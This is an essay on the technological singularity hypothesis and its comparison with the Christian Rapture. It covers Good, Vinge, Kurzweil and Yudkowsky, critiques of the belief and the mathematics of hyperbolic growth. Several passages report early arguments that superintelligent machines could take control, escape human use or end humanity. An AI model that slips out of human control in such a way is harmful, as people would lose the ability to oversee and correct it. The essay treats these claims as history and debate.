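# The Technological Singularity as a Rapture-like Transition: Whether Humans and AIs Could Transcend Together at a Sudden Break

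## What the singularity hypothesis claims and where it came from

Some writers expect greater-than-human intelligence to bring about a technological singularity, a transition after which earlier ways of understanding human affairs would no longer apply. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. People who expect a singularity disagree about what would happen to humans in it. Some think AIs would leave humanity behind, or end it. Others think technologically enhanced people would go through the transition together with the AIs. Critics mock the idea as "the rapture of the nerds".

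A superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual activity. Vinge called a mind of human quality that ran very fast "weakly" superhuman, and a mind that was better in kind "strongly" superhuman. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of thinking by a sped-up dog's mind would add up to any human insight. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which intelligent systems design better ones, which then design better ones again. It is one proposed cause of a singularity, though Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use both terms for the same chain of events. Uploading is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. It is one way a human might become superintelligent instead of being overtaken.

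### The history of the word

The earliest known use of "singularity" in roughly this sense is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on early computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, he wrote, human life could not go on in its familiar form.

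That single sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it follows a remark about whether people would go on valuing abstract science. It doesn't mention machines smarter than people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, treats it as von Neumann's own statement and reads it as claiming that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only that progress was accelerating. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, calls it von Neumann's "canonical definition", but one paraphrased sentence is too little to serve as one.

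The statistician Irving John Good supplied a mechanism. In the passage that Vinge and most later writers quote, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

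Alan Turing expressed a similar idea before Good did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, cites Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would before long outstrip human powers and take control. It also cites a 1959 paper in which Good described the same mechanism before he named it.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is hopeful, even urgent, in tone. Good began by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that it would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks like a good guess today. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, since other machines would design them. His guess about timing was worse, as he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

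Vinge joined Good's mechanism to von Neumann's word "singularity", apparently without knowing at first that von Neumann had used it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints Vinge's account. It struck him on a scientific panel in 1982 that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, things would very soon be different, and "in some sense unknowable", because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. He published the idea in *Omni* in January 1983, comparing the transition to the centre of a black hole and complaining, as a novelist, that it had made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

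Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from von Neumann's, which he read as ordinary technological progress carried to an extreme. For Vinge, the singularity is essentially the creation of something smarter than humans. Without that, he wrote in 1993, we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge presented the 1993 essay at a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored. In it he listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

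- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the "awake" computer is AI in the usual sense. The interface and biological routes start by enhancing people, so the hypothesis included humans from the beginning as possible subjects of the change as well as its victims. The network route is a mixed case, since Vinge counted the users as part of what wakes up. He called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, a term that now also covers biological enhancement. He thought IA was very likely a much easier route to superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution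 has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. IA also had the appeal that, unlike AI, it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendance" (his spelling).

Three of the four routes, all but biology, depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. People would then have very powerful machines that never woke up. He returned to this possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

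### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil's 2005 book brought the word to a much larger audience and changed its meaning. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a "future period", whereas Vinge had spoken of an event, and he predicts it by extrapolation. He estimates that the rate at which fundamental technical approaches replace one another doubles every decade. Ten such doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. By his figures, the power of information technology grows even faster, doubling about every year, and the growth rate itself is rising.

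He argues that before the middle of the century the curve will be so steep that it looks vertical. Mathematically, though, he says there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite. The change looks like a break to observers with our present limitations, which he expects people to overcome by merging with their technology and becoming smarter along with it.

### Acceleration, discontinuity, superintelligence

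Although these definitions differ widely, Eden thinks the writers are discussing one thing. After several years of running conference sessions on the subject and co-editing a volume of essays and rebuttals, he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three components. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, past which we cannot understand or foresee events. Superintelligence is the arrival of minds, artificial or posthuman, to which our ordinary measures of intelligence no longer meaningfully apply.

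The formula is useful mainly because a person can accept some parts of it and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence. He tracks the rise of complexity in galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. According to Eden, he also expects evolution's next leap to be something beyond sentient beings. But he rejects the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale. Von Neumann, if Vinge read him correctly, accepted acceleration and a break in history without superintelligence.

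Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and advocate of the intelligence explosion, comes closest to accepting superintelligence and discontinuity but not acceleration. In a short post on the meanings of "singularity" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he notes that an intelligence explosion need not follow a smooth exponential path. On that view, past progress could have been uneven or even flat, and the first mind capable of improving itself would still change everything. But he rejects acceleration only in part, since he expects progress to speed up enormously once the explosion starts, and Eden would count that as acceleration too.

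In the second component of his definition, Eden allows the turning point to last anything from a few hours to several decades, so a person can satisfy the definition without believing in anything sudden. Kurzweil therefore fits it despite denying any rupture in the curve.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky's own sorting cuts the subject differently, by argument. Each of his three schools has a modest core claim and a strong claim.

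The core claim of Accelerating Change, Kurzweil's school, is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely.

Event Horizon is Vinge's school, and Yudkowsky regards it as the original meaning of "singularity". Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from one with better gadgets. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that you would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to know where it would move. Vinge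 made nearly as strong a claim in a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, when he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. In Yudkowsky's example, humans with brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it) would probably use their enhanced minds to design the next generation of interfaces.

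Yudkowsky argues that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. He describes how Kurzweil's school conflicts with the other two. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what those minds will do, which Vinge says nobody can. They are also assuming that those minds won't speed up the trend, whereas Good says they will. Vinge and Good are easier to reconcile, because someone can be confident that a runaway will happen and have no idea what will come of it. Vinge more or less believed this himself.

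The confusion about the word persists. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way and also that it was part of one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. These two claims are consistent in Kurzweil's sense of the word but nearly contradictory in Vinge's.

### The strong version, and who holds it

The most ambitious form of the hypothesis combines three claims from different schools: the change is sudden, nobody living before it can foresee what follows, and humans and AIs make the transition together, so that people take part in the new order instead of merely witnessing it or dying of it. The main writers' positions on these claims are as follows.

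| Writer | Sudden? | Beyond foresight? | Humans and AIs cross together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes, by implication | In part: he would not guess how later machines would work | No, human intelligence is "left far behind" |
| Vinge | Probably, perhaps in "the blink of an eye" | Yes, though he sketches a few features | Possibly; extinction is possible too |
| Kurzweil | Only as it looks to unenhanced people | No, foresight is difficult but not impossible | Yes |
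| Yudkowsky | Yes | He attributes the absolute form of this claim to Vinge | Left open; enhanced humans could start the loop |

None of them forecasts all of this. Vinge comes closest, since he holds the claims about suddenness and foresight and wants the remaining one to be true. He asked what we would wish for if we could tailor the Singularity, and answered that humans should "become their own successors", but he offered this as an extravagant hope. He began his discussion of IA expecting to find a safer path, and ended it sure only that the IA proposals deserved consideration and might give us more options.

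Kurzweil is the one who both firmly predicts that humans and AIs will transcend together and denies that there will be a sudden break. I suspect the two views are connected.

He can expect people to keep up because he thinks the growth is continuous and people merge with the technology throughout. If the growth is not continuous, as in Good's and Vinge's accounts, someone has to explain how humans could join a process that may be over in hours. The strong version of the hypothesis needs artificial minds and posthuman people to emerge at the same time, but Eden treats these as separate singularities, the first usually a threat and the second usually a promise.

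## The comparison with the Christian Rapture and what it proves

Critics who call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds" are comparing it to a particular Protestant belief, in which Christ suddenly takes living believers up from the earth, gives them new bodies and leaves everyone else behind. The critics are joking, but they also imply that people who expect to escape death through a sudden transformation expect it because they want it, and deserve less trust for that reason. The argument depends on the likeness between the two beliefs, which is much closer for some singularity writers than for others.

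### The doctrine

Believers rest the doctrine mainly on three passages of the New Testament. In 1 Thessalonians 4:16–17 Paul wrote that Christ will come down from heaven, that dead believers will rise first, and that living believers will then be "caught up together with them in the clouds". The word "rapture" comes from the Latin verb for "caught up" in that verse. In 1 Corinthians 15:51–52 Paul wrote that not everyone will die but all will change, "in the twinkling of an eye", into a form that cannot decay. The secrecy and the separation come from Matthew 24:36–41, where Jesus tells his disciples that nobody knows the day or the hour, and that of two men working in a field one will be taken and the other left. (Many scholars think "taken" there means taken away to judgment, since Jesus has just compared the scene to Noah's flood. On that reading the man left in the field is the lucky one.)

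For most of Christian history, readers generally took these passages to describe a single event, the return of Christ at the end of the age. In the 1830s John Nelson Darby, an Anglo-Irish clergyman and an early leader of the Plymouth Brethren, divided that return into two stages. He taught that Christ would first remove the true believers, and that everyone else would live through a period of terrible suffering, the Tribulation, before he came back to rule.

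Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) and later the *Left Behind* novels took this scheme to a mass audience. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who grew up in rural New Mexico, remembers seeing Rapture paintings in petrol stations and hardware shops, usually showing cars crashing because their virtuous drivers had vanished. In a book extract on the Powell's website, he says Singularity books are as common in computer science departments as Rapture pictures are in evangelical bookshops.

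The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares Lindsey with Kurzweil in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012). Lindsey promised believers bodies that would not age, hurt or decay, and told readers who disliked their face or weight that they would be pleased with their new bodies. He also estimated roughly when the Rapture would happen, though Jesus had said nobody could. He took the foundation of Israel in 1948 as the main sign and thought the remaining events could follow within about forty years.

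### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "the Rapture of the nerds" goes back in some form to at least 1998. The SF Encyclopedia quotes "the Rapture for nerds" from a character in *The Cassini Division*, a novel the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod published that year. Shalizi's (1999) review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, uses the same wording, so "of the nerds" is probably a later alteration. The historian Nils Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, instead takes the phrase for a reference to *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel that Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published in 2012. In MacLeod's novel, characters use the phrase as a joke, but the nerds really did have their Rapture.

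MacLeod may not have coined the phrase. Stross credited him with it in an interview that Canavan (2008) reproduced on his blog. But in The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online conversation about their novel, Stross reported that MacLeod claimed to have picked it up elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where, and promised to ask him again.

The comparison is older than the novel. Mark Dery's *Escape Velocity* (1996) attacked enthusiasts of 1990s computer culture for rhetoric that promises "deliverance from human history and mortality", a phrase quoted by Kirkus Reviews. In November of that year, a member who signed himself Lyle made the comparison on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He wrote, without meaning it as an insult, that the idea of the singularity "has its roots in the Bible".

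Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a sympathetic book about the singularity in 1997, mentioned the Rapture by name. In Brin, Broderick and others (1998), *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he admitted that the prediction was "profoundly suspect" because religious prophets had made similar ones, and he thought it a pity that the dates nearly coincided. Broderick (2012) was still asking whether the event might be a secular mix of the Apocalypse and the Second Coming. He called the event "the Spike". Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his blog The Technium, that critics use this term to hint at the Rapture. Broderick, however, explained it by the shape of the curve on a graph.

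### Six marks of a rapture-like event

A singularity would need six features of the Christian doctrine to count as rapture-like. It would come suddenly, at a time nobody could know in advance, and what followed would be beyond present understanding. The people who took part would receive transformed bodies and escape death, they would transcend together, and others would stay behind. The accounts of Vinge, Kurzweil and Good match this description to very different degrees.

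| Mark | Vinge | Kurzweil | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Probably | Only in appearance | By implication |
| At an hour nobody can know | No, he expected it between 2005 and 2030 | No, he says 2045 | No, he guessed before 2000 |
| Beyond present understanding | Yes | Partly, though he describes it at length | Partly |
| New bodies, no more death | Possible, but so is extinction | Yes | He does not promise it |
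| People go up together | He hopes so | Yes | No |
| Others stay behind | Perhaps all of humanity | People who die too soon | All of humanity |

The full "rapture of the nerds" needs both Vinge's sudden break and Kurzweil's salvation, so the mockery fits the two writers' ideas combined better than it fits either writer's alone. Kelly aims his comparison at Kurzweil's version. He lists the repaired bodies, the minds full of wisdom, the escape from death and the nearness of the date, and observes that a person only has to live long enough to reach it.

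Believers in the Rapture have often set dates for it, although Matthew rules this out. An article in the religious magazine First Things, *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, appeared the day before a date that someone had announced for the Second Coming. The first parallel it lists is that both events are supposed to happen at a specific moment. Cole-Turner finds that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. By giving a date, Kurzweil departs from the Bible but resembles the modern prophecy writers, whose predictions have a poor record.

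A more serious mismatch is that God brings about the Rapture while believers wait, whereas people would build a singularity, at least to begin with, and could in principle decide not to. Faith would make no difference either, since a sceptic with the right implant would go through as easily as a believer. Cole-Turner thinks the human role is the main difference between Kurzweil and the religious writers, but he warns against overstating it. In Kurzweil's account, people create the technology that starts the transition, but superhuman intelligence then takes over, leaving humans with little more to do than Lindsey's believers.

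Vinge also feared the Singularity. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he says that the human era will end and asks whether anyone can guide events "so that we may survive". He complained that Good had left out the most disturbing consequence of Good's own idea, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, his closest analogy was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom, a rise that no other animal shared.

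I. J. Good's account fits the Rapture comparison worst of all. In it, machines make the transition while people stay as they are, and people are safe if the machines are docile. His account lacks most of the features that make a singularity resemble the Rapture, so anyone who uses the comparison to discredit his argument for an intelligence explosion has to do so without them.

### Scholars on the likeness

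The most developed scholarly case comes from Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology. He gives the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a set of beliefs that he finds mainly in Kurzweil and in the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) argued for uploading. Geraci's model is the ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypse, as in the Book of Revelation or 4 Ezra, which is broader than Darby's Rapture. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, set out its four parts:

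- The world divides into a good half and a bad half. For the ancient writers these were good and evil, and for the modern ones they are mind and body, or machine and biology.
- People are trapped in the wrong half. Moravec laments that brains learn slowly and that death destroys everything a person knows.
- A glorious new world will end the division. For Moravec and Kurzweil it is a universe full of computation.
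- People will enter the new world in a purified form, as uploaded minds.

Resurrection has a counterpart as well, because both writers expect future minds to simulate the dead accurately enough to bring them back. In their scheme, humans and AIs also transcend together, because the machines will become so intelligent that people can match them only by merging with them. Uploading therefore lets people keep up with the machines as well as avoid death.

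Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, makes the stronger claim that these beliefs result from the pervasive apocalyptic beliefs of Western religion. He supports it with the parallels themselves and with a contrast to Japan. There, he argues, Shinto and Buddhist ideas make it natural to think of a robot as having a spirit, or as part of the world that Buddhism hopes to save, and nobody has to leave the body behind. This is suggestive, but Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion, so one comparison is weak evidence that religion is the cause. Another explanation is that people in most cultures want to avoid death, and that hopes of avoiding it tend to look alike. The religious and technological versions could then resemble each other without either having come from the other.

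Geraci wants to explain why these ideas attract publicity and money, and he says they deserve public debate whether or not they are plausible. The truth of the predictions hardly matters for that purpose, so anyone who cites "Apocalyptic AI" as a refutation of Kurzweil claims more for it than Geraci does.

Cole-Turner doesn't reach a verdict either. He suggests that centuries of Christianity may have created a culture that always expects a radically different future, or that the singularity's advocates may be inventing a new religion and a new god. As an example of what usually happens to such predictions, he describes how the first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades, then revised the timetable and kept the faith when that didn't happen. Lindsey's forty years ran out around 1988, but Vinge's window doesn't close until 2030, so it is too early to say that his prediction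 has failed in the same way.

Two chapters of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 volume that Eden co-edited, address whether belief in the singularity is a matter of faith. In "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines the promise of immortality through uploading. In "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic", Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that believers in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith, without adequate reasons. They place the singularity in a class of weighty, unseen events that are remote in time, the best known being the miracles of Christianity, and ask what could justify believing in such an event. They find that the case for a singularity meets neither a rationalist standard of argument nor an empiricist one, but they don't conclude that the singularity won't happen.

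This is a better objection than the joke because it depends very little on the likeness to religion. The charge that the arguments fail would be just as damaging if nobody had heard of the Rapture. It is also easier to answer, since one good argument or a body of new evidence would be enough.

### Heaven, hell and nothing in between

Kelly returned to the subject in a September 2026 podcast with Gilman. He still thought the phrase had some merit. It bothered him that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between". Kelly is religious himself, so he isn't mocking faith. He calls himself a "protopian", meaning that he expects the world to improve slowly and unevenly, with new problems at each step.

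Gilman extends the complaint by drawing on Eric Voegelin, a mid-twentieth-century German-American political philosopher. Voegelin accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", meaning to bring the final judgment into ordinary history as something humans could carry out. Gilman thinks Silicon Valley is doing the same without having read Voegelin. He includes both those who expect extinction and those who expect abundance, because in both stories a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon settle everything.

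Kelly is right that anyone who considers only the two extremes has skipped many possibilities. Vinge did consider the outcomes in between, describing a future in which hardware performance levelled off and the machines never woke up. But an outcome isn't improbable just because it is extreme. Someone who thinks the outcomes in between are unlikely may have a good reason, even if Kelly finds that view silly.

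### The debunking argument

A debunking argument attacks a belief through the way people came to hold it. Here it runs roughly as follows:

1. Belief in a singularity closely resembles a religious hope.
2. People form and keep hopes of that kind whatever the evidence.
3. So belief in a singularity deserves less trust than its advocates ask for.

The resemblance is strong for Kurzweil, partial for Vinge and faint for Good, so the argument's force varies among them. The argument also has a gap. To infer a shared weakness from a resemblance, the critic has to show that people believe in the singularity *for the same reasons* that they believe in a religious hope. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011), a pseudonymous believer's reply to the critics, illustrates the gap by noting that a cheetah and a car are both fast, but a car is not a cheetah. Heart transplants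 also prolong life, but that doesn't make surgery a religion.

Some critics argue from psychology. CBC Network's *That New Time Transhumanism Religion* (2013), a post by a writer on bioethics, claims that transhumanism makes up for the "psychic damage" of lost religious belief. That may be true of some people, but it is weak evidence because it is a guess about other people's motives. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a December 1996 message to the Extropians list, the writer insisted that his views came from his own experience of differences in intelligence and not from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". His denial is also weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own motives.

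Better evidence comes from believers who give their reasons. The novelist David Brin, in the 1998 comments on Vinge, warned that bright people have put their faith in dreams of transcendence for centuries. He then said he believed a singularity was very likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save us. This is a good reason to want a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest". The website for which Singularity Utopia wrote aimed to bring the singularity sooner by raising awareness of it rather than through engineering.

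Kelly has proposed a more general sign of wishful thinking: people who predict a very utopian future always predict that it will arrive before they die, according to a remark of his quoted by a participant in the WELL discussion. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), using 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found no such pattern. They did find that predictors strongly favoured dates fifteen to twenty-five years after the time of writing. Careful weighing of evidence shouldn't produce that preference either, but it doesn't suggest that the predictors were hoping to escape their own deaths.

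Fear is another difficulty for the second premise. Vinge believed in the event and dreaded much of what it might bring, and wishful thinking does not easily explain a belief that one's own species may be about to die. Gilman has a possible answer, that prophecy gratifies the ego whether the news is good or bad. This is probably partly right. But if hope and dread both count as suspicious motives, it is hard to say what belief about a very large event would not be suspect.

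The usual reply to this argument is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Inferring falsehood from a disreputable origin is the genetic fallacy. Lyle unintentionally gave an example when he pointed out that Pascal, Newton, Leibniz and Euler were all serious Christians and that modern science grew up in a Christian culture. If Christian roots discredited the singularity, they would also discredit calculus. Critics of the singularity can be dismissed in the same way, and no more convincingly, as when Singularity Utopia suggests that science-fiction writers mock it because it threatens to outdo their stories.

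A careful debunker can accept all this, because the conclusion was only about trust. Other people's belief in a claim is evidence for it only if they would be less likely to believe it if it were false. If hope alone explains why people believe in the singularity, they would be equally likely to believe in it whether or not it was coming, so the likelihood ratio (the ratio between those two probabilities) is one. The number of believers and their confidence should then neither raise nor lower anybody's estimate of the singularity's probability. That estimate should depend on the independent arguments, and Good's hopes don't affect the strength of his argument about machines that design machines.

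Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a similar complaint about a different origin. According to Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, they object that debates about AI grow out of 1990s science fiction, especially Vinge's. Those visions predate large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, by decades, so they can't have come from studying such systems. This is a fair reason not to treat Vinge as an authority on today's machines, but it doesn't count against his prediction, because a forecast has to be made before the events that test it.

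The comparison with the Rapture can direct suspicion to the claims that rest more on hope than on reasoning. If Good's argument works, it supports the arrival of very intelligent machines, but not immortality or humans transcending alongside the machines. Kelly himself questions the claim about immortality, on the grounds that our selves may not be portable and that superintelligence might not be enough to overcome bodily death quickly. Immortality and shared transcendence are the parts of the picture that people would most like to be true and that Good's mechanism supports least, so they need separate arguments.

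Wishful thinking can also spoil a discussion without making anyone's conclusion false. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist whom Broderick quotes in the 1998 comments, thought the most dangerous idea of the singularity was that people would become something completely different and unknowable. Admirers of this idea tend to end discussions by declaring that nothing about the world afterwards can be predicted, much as a religious believer might appeal to the will of God, and those who see it as destiny come to feel helpless. The claim that the change would be sudden is easier to test in ordinary ways, because it is about rates of growth. Kelly makes a mathematical objection to it as well as the comparison with the Rapture, and the mathematical objection doesn't depend on whether believers want the singularity to happen.

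## Four meanings of discontinuity

People who say a singularity would break history in two may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

- An infinite value in finite time is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. The formula for some quantity reaches infinity at a definite date.
- A jump off trend is a sudden change in the level of a quantity, far from where its past growth would have taken it.
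- A change of growth regime is a lasting change in how fast a quantity grows, such as followed the arrival of farming and of industry.
- A limit of prediction is a point beyond which observers cannot tell what will happen, whatever the quantities are doing.

The black-hole metaphor makes these meanings easy to mix up, because a black hole has two relevant parts. At the centre, according to theory, density becomes infinite. Around the centre is the event horizon, a boundary from behind which no light escapes. Vinge compared the transition to the centre, but he was mostly concerned that we can't see ahead, which fits the horizon better. Eden uses the horizon to explain the discontinuity, and thinks the word "singularity" came from black holes, not mathematics. That is doubtful for Ulam's 1958 phrase, "essential singularity". He and von Neumann were mathematicians, the phrase is a standard term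 in the theory of complex functions, and physicists did not yet talk of "black holes". Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, without settling towards infinity or any other limit, so the mathematical term also suits unpredictability better than infinite growth.

Each kind of break can happen without the other three. Suppose a saver pays a long-expected inheritance into a bank account. The balance jumps off its trend, but it then grows at the old interest rate. If the bank announces in June that it will pay 5% instead of 1% from January, the account enters a new growth regime, but the balance doesn't jump and future balances are still easy to calculate. If a bank paid a rate of interest proportional to the balance, the formula for the balance would reach infinity in finite time, under one unchanging rule, on a date that anyone could work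 out when the account opened. Weather can involve a limit on prediction without the other breaks. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now, even in a place where the climate hasn't changed.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, so dx/dt = kx. The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting value, and it is finite at every date. The doubling time is constant at (ln 2)/k. With k = 1/50 a year, x doubles about every 35 years.

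In the simplest hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², so when x doubles, it grows four times as fast. The reciprocal 1/x falls at the constant rate k, so 1/x = 1/x0 − kt, where x0 is the starting value of x. This rearranges to x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t). As 1/x falls to zero, x goes to infinity. With x0 = 1 and k = 1/50 a year, that happens at year 50.

| Year | Exponential, dx/dt = x/50 | Hyperbolic, dx/dt = x²/50 |
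|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | No value |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then another 6.25. These times add up to fifty years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Both curves start with a growth rate of 2% a year, so an observer with only a few years of data would struggle to tell them apart.

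A quantity can double faster and faster without ever becoming infinite. The doubling time of e^(t²) approaches zero, but the function is finite at every date because its doubling times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum. When growth follows dx/dt = kx^p, x becomes infinite at a finite date only if p is greater than 1. Any such p is enough, even 1.01, though the date may be very far off.

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argues in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton CITP) that exponential growth is common and contains no singularity, however fast it is. Computing capacity has grown exponentially, doubling about 33 times in fifty years for a roughly ten-billion-fold increase, and Felten finds only the rate remarkable. A literal singularity would require machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that falls to zero. He knows of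 no theoretical reason to expect this, and adds that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially.

Felten is right about the mathematics, but his last claim is too strong. In a comment on the Princeton CITP post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over the long run. Population once grew at 0.001% a year, he wrote, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates, the doubling time falls from about 69,000 years to about 69. Christiano doesn't expect output to become infinite either, since technology and resources have limits. He asks whether there is still room for growth of 10% or 100% a year, which he thinks most people would count as a singularity. Felten's argument is about infinite values, so it doesn't address this kind of change in growth regime.

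Even careful writers confuse the two kinds of growth. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess tries to reduce Kurzweil's forecast to absurdity. He starts from Kurzweil's claims that the whole twentieth century amounted to twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, that the next equal amount would take fourteen years, and that the one after it would take seven. He keeps halving the interval until, after fifteen steps and about 27 years, humanity goes through a twentieth century's worth of change every eight hours. Bess attributes this absurdity to "the nature of exponential trends". But intervals that halve at every step add up to a finite time, in this case 28 years, so progress would become infinite by a fixed date, which never happens with exponential growth.

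If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, successive centuries' worth of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second period is about half the first, but later ones shrink more gradually, and a century's worth of progress fits into eight hours only after about 145 years, instead of 27. That may still be absurd. Bess also has a better objection, that real exponential growth eventually runs out of something it needs. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, keeps doubling only until it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart.

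### Friday 13 November 2026

One hyperbolic forecast, of human population growth, has already been fairly tested. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who helped found cybernetics, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

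The reasoning behind the formula was serious. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food and space. The three authors suggested that people might be different, because they communicate and form coalitions. A larger population could then cooperate better against nature, live better and grow faster still. So they let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

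N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the same curve as x0/(1 − k·x0·t). The typical error was about 7%, which is impressive for two millennia, although the ancient figures are themselves rough. The paper has a small slip. It gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining until doomsday, but the fitted constants make it 0.503. The slip doesn't affect the curve.

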